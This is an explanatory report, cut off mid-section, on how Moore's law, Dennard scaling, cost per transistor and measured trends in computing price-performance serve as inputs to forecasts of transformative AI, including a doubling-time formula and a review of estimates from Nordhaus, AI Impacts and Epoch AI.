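# Moore's Law and the Falling Cost of Computing as Inputs to Forecasts of Transformative AI and the Singularity

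## What a forecast from cheaper computing claims

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Over the decades, computing also became enormously cheaper, and people often use that fall in price to predict when very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. They reason that if a dollar buys more computation each year, and some amount of computation is enough for a machine that could change the world, then the machine will eventually become affordable, and one can calculate when. AI Impacts (2017), a research project on AI forecasting, noted that forecasters often use the price trend to estimate when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap, and that a break in the trend is one of the main ways such a forecast could go wrong.

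### Transistors, chips and operations

A transistor in a computer is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. The switch is on when that voltage is above a threshold and off, or very nearly off, when it is below. Engineers combine a handful of transistors into a circuit that does elementary logic on ones and zeros, and many of these circuits into a larger one that can add or multiply two numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that carries all these transistors and the wiring between them.

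An operation is one step of such work, for example one addition. AI programs mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent so that very large and very small values fit in the same space. A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it a little more widely as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. FLOP therefore measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures speed, though loose spelling ("FLOPS", "FLOPs") often blurs the difference. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a mass of examples, and the total number of operations this takes is called the training compute. A slow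 machine can perform the same total as a fast one, given more time.

There are also two ways to measure how cheap computing is. Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. The price of computation is what someone pays per operation actually performed, including chips, power and buildings, or the rent that covers them. The cost of a training run depends on the price of computation, and price-performance can make that price look lower than it is. Chip makers quote a peak speed that they calculate from the specifications, and AI Impacts warns that actual performance is lower. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a draft report on AI timelines in 2020, assumed that a training run gets about a third of the peak speed. On that assumption, an operation takes about three times as much hardware as the peak speed implies,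 and electricity is an additional cost.

### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and CMOS

Moore's Law began as a remark about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to be faulty. Beyond a certain size, the wasted chips cancel the saving, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, saw that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The evidence for this trend was thin, since he had drawn his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

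Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its sources. Annual doubling since 1959 implied growth of about 65,000-fold. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, which largely meant using less of the surface for isolation and wiring. This cleverness was nearly exhausted, and he thought it might yield another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version Intel's *Press Kit* gives today. The revision may be more instructive to a forecaster than the law, because it showed that what had looked like one steady process was the product of three, one of which was about to run out.

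Moore had also remarked in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster at the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM turned this into an exact rule. The recipe in Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, is to divide every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ, divide the voltages by κ as well, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. Current then falls by κ, and so does capacitance, the charge that a part takes up per volt. The rest is arithmetic:

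- The delay of a circuit is proportional to voltage × capacitance ÷ current, so it falls by κ.
- Its power is voltage × current, so it falls by κ².
- Its area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. With a scaling factor of κ = 5, which Dennard and colleagues tested on real transistors, 25 times as many circuits fit in the same space and each runs five times faster, yet the chip is no harder to cool. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that growth in transistor counts long depended on this scaling, because a manufacturer who kept adding transistors without it would eventually have produced a chip that melted.

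Dennard and colleagues had already reported in 1974 that shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how designers reached the point where they could no longer lower the threshold. Lowering the supply voltage alone would have made circuits slower, so the supply voltage more or less stopped falling and the κ² saving in power ended. Dennard scaling ended around 2005, but Moore's law continued because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip, so a forecaster has to distinguish between the two.

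Nearly all present chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a silicon technology that pairs two opposite types of transistor. One blocks whenever the other conducts, so current flows mainly while they switch. CMOS dates from 1963, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, the industry switched to it only in the 1980s, when chips using the older nMOS technology were getting too hot. The last nMOS chips drew more than ten watts, and a comparable CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power. Post-CMOS hardware means devices that would replace or supplement CMOS transistors, such as photonic, superconducting or reversible circuits. If CMOS is any precedent, the industry may not switch to a better device until a problem makes it worth adopting, which can take two decades.

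### Transformative AI and the singularity

Writing for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He acknowledged that this left much to judgement and added a more concrete test, which a system could pass in several ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

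Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. A system could be transformative without being either, for example if it were superb at designing experiments but poor at most other things. The 2019 paper *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* objects that terms like AGI imply that most of the concern should go to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

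Writers use "transformative AI" in different senses. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* observes that some mean change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people misread the definition, perhaps because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. This report uses the term in its larger sense, for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two forecasters who agree on every number about chips can still name different years if their definitions differ, because a smaller transformation presumably takes a less capable machine.

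The singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow. The mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known route to it in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Others use the word differently, including Ray Kurzweil, who projects present technological trends continuing smoothly past the arrival of such machines. By the summer of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were claiming that the singularity had already arrived, and it is hard to say what observation would prove them wrong.

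Transformative AI could arrive long before a singularity, or a singularity might never follow, so a date for one is not a date for the other. Kurzweil, for example, predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Transformative AI cannot arrive later than a singularity, because a singularity would itself be a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. To get from transformative AI to a singularity by Good's route, a forecaster must also assume that each improvement AI makes to AI leads on average to at least one more, even as the remaining research problems get harder, and a falling price of computation does not establish this.

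### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the argument is easy to write down.

1. Some amount of computation, the required computation, is enough for the AI system in question.
2. The price of computation falls at a known rate.
3. Someone will pay a given sum.
4. Suitable software exists by the time that sum buys enough computation.

The system therefore arrives at about the date when the given sum first buys the required computation. Cotra's model has much the same structure. According to Heim, it gives the probability that the computation needed to train a transformative system is affordable by a given year, and it calculates the affordable amount from price, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

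Forecasters have to guess how much computation transformative AI would require, because no such system exists yet. They base their estimates mainly on the human brain and the training runs of existing AI models. Making these estimates means examining the premise that enough computation would make transformative AI possible, since an amount that suffices with one training method could fall far short with another.

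The price premise takes the most work to check. A forecaster first has to choose whether to extrapolate transistor counts, chip speed or price, and then measure how fast the price of computation has fallen. Past rates help only if they continue, so the forecaster also has to judge how much conventional silicon can still improve, whether post-CMOS hardware can take over, and whether AI will speed up the design of the chips it runs on. Moore's law might slow without ending the fall in price because, as Heim points out, a buyer gets more computation per dollar either when chips get better at the same price or when the same chips get cheaper.

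The budget depends more on economics and politics than on engineering. Cotra estimated the most that anyone would spend by comparison with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A forecaster has to choose a budget before calculating a date, and a larger budget brings the date forward, as cheaper chips do.

The last premise, that someone will write suitable software, is the weakest. Without it, the argument shows only that somebody could afford the hardware. Karnofsky looked at attempts to date when affordable computers match the processing power of a human brain. He concluded that this might already have happened by 2016, and that it had very limited relevance for forecasting what AI can do. Software also affects the date because the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls each year, while its price is also falling. A calculation of the date can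 include this rate of software progress. Whether anyone will write suitable software at all is a separate question, and it affects how useful the cost of computing is to a forecaster.

### The formula

Suppose the budget buys an amount of computation C today, the system requires R, and the computation that a dollar buys doubles every T years. After t years the same budget buys C × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the basic formula:

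**years = doubling time × log₂(required computation ÷ computation the budget buys today)**

The logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings that it takes to close the gap.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spend and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. It can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but the system it wants requires 10²⁸, a thousand times more. Computation per dollar must double about ten times before the same budget covers the system. If it doubles every 1.7 years, that takes 17 years, or until 2043 counting from 2026. If it doubles every four years, that takes 40 years, or until 2066.

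Errors in the inputs do not all matter equally, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends on the required computation and the budget only through a logarithm. If the laboratory has underestimated the required computation by a factor of ten, it needs 3.3 more doublings, which add just under six years at the faster rate and about 13 at the slower one. In this example, that error changes the forecast less than using the wrong doubling time would. But an underestimate of six orders of magnitude would add about 20 doublings, or 34 years even at the faster rate.

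The formula also holds the budget, the requirement and the doubling time fixed for the whole wait. In Cotra's model, by contrast, price, spending and algorithmic efficiency each improve at a steady exponential rate for a while and then level off, according to Heim. Because improvement in the simple formula never levels off, a forecast of a 40-year wait depends on ten doublings in a row, each on schedule, regardless of what material chips are made from by then.

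## Choosing what to extrapolate: transistor counts, chip speed or price

The formula needs a doubling time, so a forecaster first has to decide which quantity to measure. For most of the last century the choice mattered little, because transistor counts, chip speed, energy efficiency and value for money all improved together, and people loosely called this combined progress Moore's law. Their rates of improvement have since diverged. A forecaster could plausibly use any of five quantities, and each can mislead for a different reason.

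| Quantity | What it measures | When its old trend broke | Error from relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | How complex a chip manufacturers can make | The count still grows, but transistors stopped getting much cheaper around 2012 | Treats more transistors as cheaper ones |
| Clock speed | How fast one processor takes its steps | Mid-2000s | Predicts absurdly fast chips before the break, and an end to progress after it |
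| Operations per joule | Computation per unit of energy | Around 2000 | Treats the electricity bill as the whole cost |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar of hardware | No comparable break, though some of the gains cannot recur | Assumes that the work splits across many chips |
| Price of a fixed AI capability | What a buyer pays for a given level of AI performance | The record is too short to tell | Counts better software as cheaper hardware |

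### How the measures came apart

Clock speed departed most clearly from its earlier trend. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second, usually measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). The power that a switching circuit uses rises in proportion to its clock speed, so once Dennard scaling ended, a faster clock made the chip hotter. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) note that chips have topped out at 1 to 5 GHz since the mid-2000s.

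Extrapolating clock speed across that break overestimates it by a factor of about a thousand. If a 3 GHz processor of 2005 had doubled in speed every two years, its successor in 2025 would have run at about 3,000 GHz. Kurzweil (2001) made a version of this assumption in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He reasoned that computing power quadrupled every 24 months because transistor counts doubled and the circuits also ran twice as fast.

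After the break, clock speed instead understates progress. It stayed flat, but the performance of Intel's processors still rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing group, explained in *Moore's Law* (2016) that designers had turned their attention from faster clocks to parallel architectures, in which many circuits work at the same time.

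Operations per joule have kept improving, but more slowly since 2000. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2010 that this measure had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. This slowdown reduces the improvement over a decade from roughly 80-fold to roughly 14-fold.

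The recent rate of improvement in AI chips is unclear. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives both an improvement of about 40% a year and a doubling about every 2.7 years. These figures conflict, because growth of 40% a year produces a doubling in about two years. The overview's own example suggests a rate closer to the slower figure. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a doubling about every two and a half years.

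Energy efficiency is also a poor proxy for price while electricity is a small part of the cost. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an A100 cost about $1 an hour to rent and drew about one kilowatt including cooling, or ten cents' worth of electricity an hour. Free electricity would have cut the cost of the computation by only a tenth. But if chips became a hundred times cheaper and electricity did not, electricity would be most of the cost.

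### The stall in cost per transistor

Transistor counts kept growing, but the trend in cost per transistor broke. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Or-Bach (2014) argued in *28 nm* that the 28 nm node was the last of Moore's law. In his view, manufacturers could still shrink transistors after it but could no longer make them cheaper, and most designs would cost more on a newer process. Because Moore's original observation was about cost, he argued, shrinking transistors without reducing their cost does not quite continue Moore's law.

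Nearly ten years later he had support from Google, a large buyer of chips. According to Or-Bach, Google's Milind Shah told a class at IEDM 2023, an engineering conference, that transistor cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm" and stayed flat from one generation to the next. Before that, the cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* adds that Shah compared the cost of 100 million gates, the small logic circuits built from transistors, and found that it had risen since 2012, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took 28 nm into mass production. The Swedish site SweClockers reports that a transistor at 90 nm cost about three times as much as one at 28 nm, and that the price has since crept up by 20 to 30%. The first figure fits the earlier trend, since three successive 30% cuts reduce the cost to about a third.

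Holt disagreed, at least about Intel. His argument starts from an identity:

**cost per transistor = cost per unit of area × area per transistor**

Each new process raises the cost of silicon per unit of area and fits more transistors into that area, so the cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than that cost. Holt accepted that the cost per unit of area was rising faster than before, but said that Intel had also increased density faster, and that its cost per transistor was still falling on the old trend at 14 nm.

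Both men had a stake in the answer. Or-Bach runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, an alternative to shrinking, and Holt's job was to shrink transistors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has neither stake. According to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, cost $9,346 on the 7 nm process and $16,988 at 5 nm, an increase of 82%. The cost per chip rose only from $233 to $238 because the gain in density offset nearly all of the extra wafer cost. These are modelled costs, and the industry site SemiWiki found that CSET's estimates of capital cost diverged from its own as the nodes got smaller. Still, they fit Or-Bach's claim better than Holt's, and forecasters who assume that twice the transistors will cost little extra are relying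 on a rule that probably stopped holding over a decade ago.

### Why a dollar still bought more operations

If new transistors are no cheaper, it seems odd that anyone pays to make them smaller. But buyers pay for computation, and CSET's *AI Chips* argues that leading-edge chips are more cost-effective than older generations. Delivering the same AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose ones, it estimates, can cost tens to thousands of times more. Another identity shows where the gain can come from:

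**FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per transistor per clock cycle × clock cycles per second**

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the eight-chip systems that Nvidia sold with its A100 (about 2020) and H100 (about 2023) chips. The number of transistors rose from 432 billion to 640 billion, but the price after inflation rose slightly faster, from $226,000 to $349,000, so a dollar bought slightly fewer transistors. It still bought 2.1 times as many FLOP/s. All of that gain came from a clock that ran 40% faster and transistors that each did about 50% more operations per cycle (1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1).

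One pair of products is weak evidence, and these prices reflect demand as well as manufacturing cost. In the previous generation, from the V100 to the A100, transistors per dollar doubled and the clock slowed by 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore did not expect the H100's faster clock to start a trend. So designers have the most influence over operations per transistor, which they have raised in several ways.

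They began with parallelism. A conventional processor uses much of its area to run one sequence of instructions quickly, for example by predicting which instruction comes next and keeping copies of recent data close by. A graphics processor (GPU) omits most of that circuitry and uses the space for thousands of simple arithmetic units, each of which can be fairly slow. This suits neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, because they mostly multiply matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated independently.

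Matrix units take the idea further. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices requires 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so a circuit that reads both matrices at once can fetch each number once and use it four times. In general, multiplying two n × n matrices requires n³ multiplications on 2n² numbers, so each number is used n times. One instruction replaces dozens, and more of the chip's transistors do arithmetic instead of fetching data and decoding instructions.

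Numbers with fewer bits (ones and zeros) are less precise, but they take up less memory and need fewer transistors for arithmetic. Developers found that AI models still work well enough with much less precise arithmetic, and common formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, as a rough rule.

Advanced packaging mostly helps a chip get closer to its peak speed, which it falls short of when its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Manufacturers make logic and memory by different processes on different wafers, so they cannot simply shrink both onto one chip, but they can mount them side by side or stack them. Or-Bach describes how AMD and TSMC adopted hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips directly, to get around this. Price-performance based on peak speed will include the cost but miss most of the benefit. The cost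 is not small, since high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI.

### Gains that can happen only once

For decades the industry could repeatedly make transistors smaller and cheaper. Most of the gains that replaced this can't be repeated in the same way. For example, a number format cannot shrink below one bit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, worth about a factor of eight by Epoch AI's rule. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and they would be worth at most another factor of four, even if AI models still worked with one-bit numbers. Epoch AI thinks little or no room is left in practice.

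Parallel design has a similar limit. Designers can get more operations per transistor by shifting transistors from instruction-handling to arithmetic, but only until nearly all of them do arithmetic. After that, adding parallel units requires more transistors, and buyers pay the full price of those if transistors no longer get cheaper.

It is less clear how much chip design can still improve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that the H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation per cycle, a figure that looks reducible. But Google designed its TPU v4 chip specifically for AI and achieved nearly the same efficiency as Nvidia's A100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that designs are converging because they are close to optimal, or because designers have run out of clever ideas. The similarity might also mean that two companies facing the same constraints copied each other's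 habits.

A forecaster can at least check how much of a past trend came from gains that cannot be repeated. Suppose price-performance rose 64-fold over 12 years, doubling six times, or once every two years. If shorter number formats supplied an eightfold gain, they account for three of those doublings. The repeatable gains then produced only three doublings in 12 years, or one every four years. At that rate, the laboratory in the earlier example, which needed about ten doublings, would wait 40 years instead of 20. Moore used the same method to revise his forecast in 1975.

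The argument against such a correction is that new one-time gains have kept appearing. A forecaster in 2005 could have extrapolated the price trend correctly without foreseeing matrix units. This is a fair reason not to assume that progress will stop when the current list of gains runs out. But a forecaster who expects more such gains is making a claim about future inventions, and should count it as a separate assumption.

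### Kurzweil's measure and Amdahl's law

Kurzweil gave the best-known argument for tracking price. He wrote that feature size is only one contributor to progress and that even the number of transistors leaves a great deal out. He preferred "computational speed per unit cost" because it also captures improvements in computer design, such as parallel processing and caching (keeping recent data close to the processor). He plotted this measure for 49 machines across the twentieth century and expected its growth to outlast Moore's law, which he thought would end by 2019.

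He chose this measure well, because it includes the kinds of improvement that kept making computing cheaper after clock speeds levelled off and transistors stopped getting cheaper. It also measures what people buy with a computing budget. But it doesn't account for whether work can be done in parallel. This mattered less in 2001, when a new processor was still usually a faster one. Today's gains come largely from doing more things at once, and a thousand cheap processors can match one very fast processor only if the work can be divided among all of them.

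The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 what happens when it does not. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then N processors finish it faster by a factor of

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)**

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 95 hours of the work can be split across several processors but the other five cannot. Each processor rents for $1 an hour, and the user keeps all of them until the job is done.

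| Processors | Hours to finish | Speed-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | $100 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | $145 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | $595 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 | $5,095 |

The job takes at least five hours, however many processors the user rents. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 saves less than an hour and costs an extra $4,500, because nearly all the machines sit idle most of the time. Halving the rent would halve the bill, but the job would still take at least five hours. A processor with twice the serial speed would cut that minimum to two and a half hours, but rising clock speeds no longer provide that improvement.

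Users can often avoid the problem by giving the machines a bigger job. If the parallel part grows a thousandfold, to 95,000 hours, and the serial part stays at five, then 1,000 processors finish in 100 hours, 950 times faster than one processor. AI training largely works this way, because developers with more chips usually train larger models on more data. But a training run adjusts the model in steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so developers spread each step over thousands of chips but cannot run all the steps at once.

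Price-performance is therefore useful for forecasting when somebody can afford a given total of operations, but much less useful for forecasts about speed. If the predicted system has to follow a long chain of reasoning or react in real time, a laboratory might be able to afford all the operations and still not finish them in time.

### The price of a fixed AI capability

Forecasters could instead track the price of what people want from computing, such as a correct answer to a hard science question. That price has been falling much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined records of what AI companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor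 of about 5 to 10 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. They attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight figure by a hardware factor of about 1.4 a year, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. On this estimate, hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

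The split is rough. The 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic factor runs from about 1.5 to 6.8, and the gain disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues included the open-weight models that were not good value. The hardware factor also has a small problem. They assume hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the source they cite has performance per dollar improving by around 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

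Estimates of the overall rate differ because each study holds something different fixed. In a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index, covering the whole market and not just the cheapest model at each level. He measured the price per token, the small chunk of text by which companies charge, and adjusted it for capability. This adjusted price fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from more capable models going on sale at similar prices, and the adjusted price did not fall in the last seven months of the period.

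Zhu's result also depends on the choice of measure. When he dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models stayed in almost the same order, but the gaps between them changed and most versions of his index fell much more slowly. He could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what buyers care about, and he withdrew the claim of a decline he had made in an earlier version of the paper. His data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Emberson and Roodman's figure.

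*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, provides an even clearer example of the same difficulty. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But on questions that both older and newer models answered with full credit, the median cost per answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. When compared within each question, the cost rose, because the length of answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell.

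All of these series mix hardware with software and profit margins, so none of them can replace the price of computation in the formula. Suppose a forecaster needs a thousandfold improvement. This takes about 20 years if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, and just over four if the forecaster uses the 5.3-fold annual fall in the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score. Adding software progress of 3.2-fold a year to the second estimate shortens it to two and a half years, but this counts software progress twice, since the price decline already includes it.

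Forecasters also cannot track the price of a capability before somebody sells it, and transformative AI is not yet for sale. The nearest equivalent is the best model available at any given time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running those models on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

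## Measuring how fast the price of computation falls

To calculate an arrival date, a forecaster needs to know how fast hardware alone gets cheaper. Analysts' estimates of the doubling time of price-performance range from just over one year to nearly five. The pace has varied from decade to decade, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

### Fitting the trend

An analyst starts by listing machines with their speeds, prices and release dates, adjusts the prices for inflation, and divides each speed by its price. Price-performance that grows by the same percentage every year makes an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm makes a straight line. So the analyst takes logarithms and looks for the line that comes closest to the points:

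**log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year**

The slope b is the gain per year in orders of magnitude. A tenfold gain takes 1 ÷ b years and a doubling takes 0.301 ÷ b years, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For example, a slope of 0.122 means a tenfold gain every 8.2 years, a doubling about every 2.5 years, and growth of 32% a year.

Economists often quote logarithmic growth rates, which can be mistaken for ordinary percentages. A logarithmic rate is the slope of a quantity's natural logarithm over time, and for fast growth it is well below the ordinary percentage. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% a year in ordinary terms and 69% in logarithmic terms. A logarithmic rate g is equivalent to an ordinary rate of e^g − 1.

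### Nordhaus's long series

The longest series comes from the Yale economist Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with calculation by hand. No single test can cover that range, because an adding machine cannot run a modern program. Nordhaus therefore used addition speed for the earliest devices, a formula that weighs several features of a machine for those from the Second World War to about 1975, and benchmark programs for later ones.

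Errors could have accumulated where he joined these measures. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test and 410 billion times as fast in his index, a small discrepancy over such a range.

His costs include running the machine as well as buying it, so they are closer to the price of computation than to price-performance. He spread the purchase price over the machine's working life by assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. On those assumptions, a $1,000 machine costs about $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before operating costs.

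Before the 1940s, performance per dollar improved by only about 3% a year. The trend changed, most likely in 1944, and from 1945 the improvement averaged 45% a year. That is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 57% a year, or a doubling about every year and a half. Reading it as an ordinary percentage would give a doubling every 1.9 years. The mistake is easy to make because *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the same work, put growth since 1940 at 55% a year, which appears to be an ordinary percentage. If so, the two estimates agree almost exactly, even though the later one looks like a downward revision.

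Growth rates varied widely around the long-run average. Growth was 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% after that (both logarithmic), equivalent to doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years. During the 1970s it was only 22%, and Nordhaus could not explain why. An analyst extrapolating from that decade in 1980 would have expected a tenfold gain to take about ten years, but at the growth rate after 1980 it took less than four.

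The US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 50 to 58%. One reason for the difference is that a computer's price covers much besides computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809.

### The slowdown that AI Impacts measured

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long series and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century, a doubling every 1.2 years. Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years.

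The four series agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Nordhaus and one other team took much of their data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another series was a Wikipedia table. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the table's latest price and couldn't; the lowest price it could find was more than ten times higher.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) checked whether the trend still held and reported that a tenfold gain in computation per dollar was now taking 10 to 16 years, which is a doubling every 3 to 4.8 years. It used GPUs, then the cheapest source of FLOP/s, and took their peak speeds in 32-bit arithmetic and their launch prices mostly from Wikipedia. A second estimate used old web pages recovered from Passmark, which publishes benchmark results. This estimate followed the 95th percentile of the top 50 scores for value, because the very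 best scores looked like errors, and found a doubling every 3.7 years, or a tenfold gain every 12.

Recent trends are harder to measure than long ones. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, pointed out that very inaccurate data is good enough to measure a trend that spans ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but could completely hide a few years' progress. Suppose that price-performance really grows tenfold every five years, and that a faulty conversion between benchmarks makes the last measurement about three times too low, or half an order of magnitude. Over 60 years, the analyst measures a gain of 11.5 orders of magnitude instead of 12, so the estimated time for a tenfold gain rises only from 5 years to 5.2. Over five years, the analyst measures half an order of magnitude instead of one, so the estimate doubles to ten years.

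AI Impacts also worried that any remaining errors probably made its answer look more believable than it should, because it had found many of its errors by investigating results that looked unbelievable. Still, two sources gave similar rates, and neither showed the pace changing between 2011 and 2017.

### Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, again using peak speeds. Across all the GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, almost exactly the 2.5 years Cotra had assumed in her draft report. The doubling time changed when Epoch AI fitted the trend to only some of the chips, or used speeds for 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit.

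| Chips | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| GPUs used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Top GPUs in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| GPUs with 16-bit figures | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69 to 3.62 |

When Epoch AI selected the GPUs with the most FLOP/s per dollar, it found that this measure took 9.8 years to improve tenfold. That is just below the range of 10 to 16 years found by AI Impacts, which also tracked the cheapest computation available. Part of the gap between the two studies therefore probably comes from which chips each one included, rather than from a change in the industry.

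The chips used for machine learning research seemed to improve faster than the rest, but there were only 26 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. It may also reflect laboratories buying better chips as their budgets grew. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three implausible.

### The 2026 estimate

A study of chips as they come on the market can give a model that hardly sold the same weight as one that sold in the millions. Epoch AI avoided this in its 2026 estimate by measuring what the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

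**performance per dollar = total peak performance of the chips sold ÷ total dollars spent on them**

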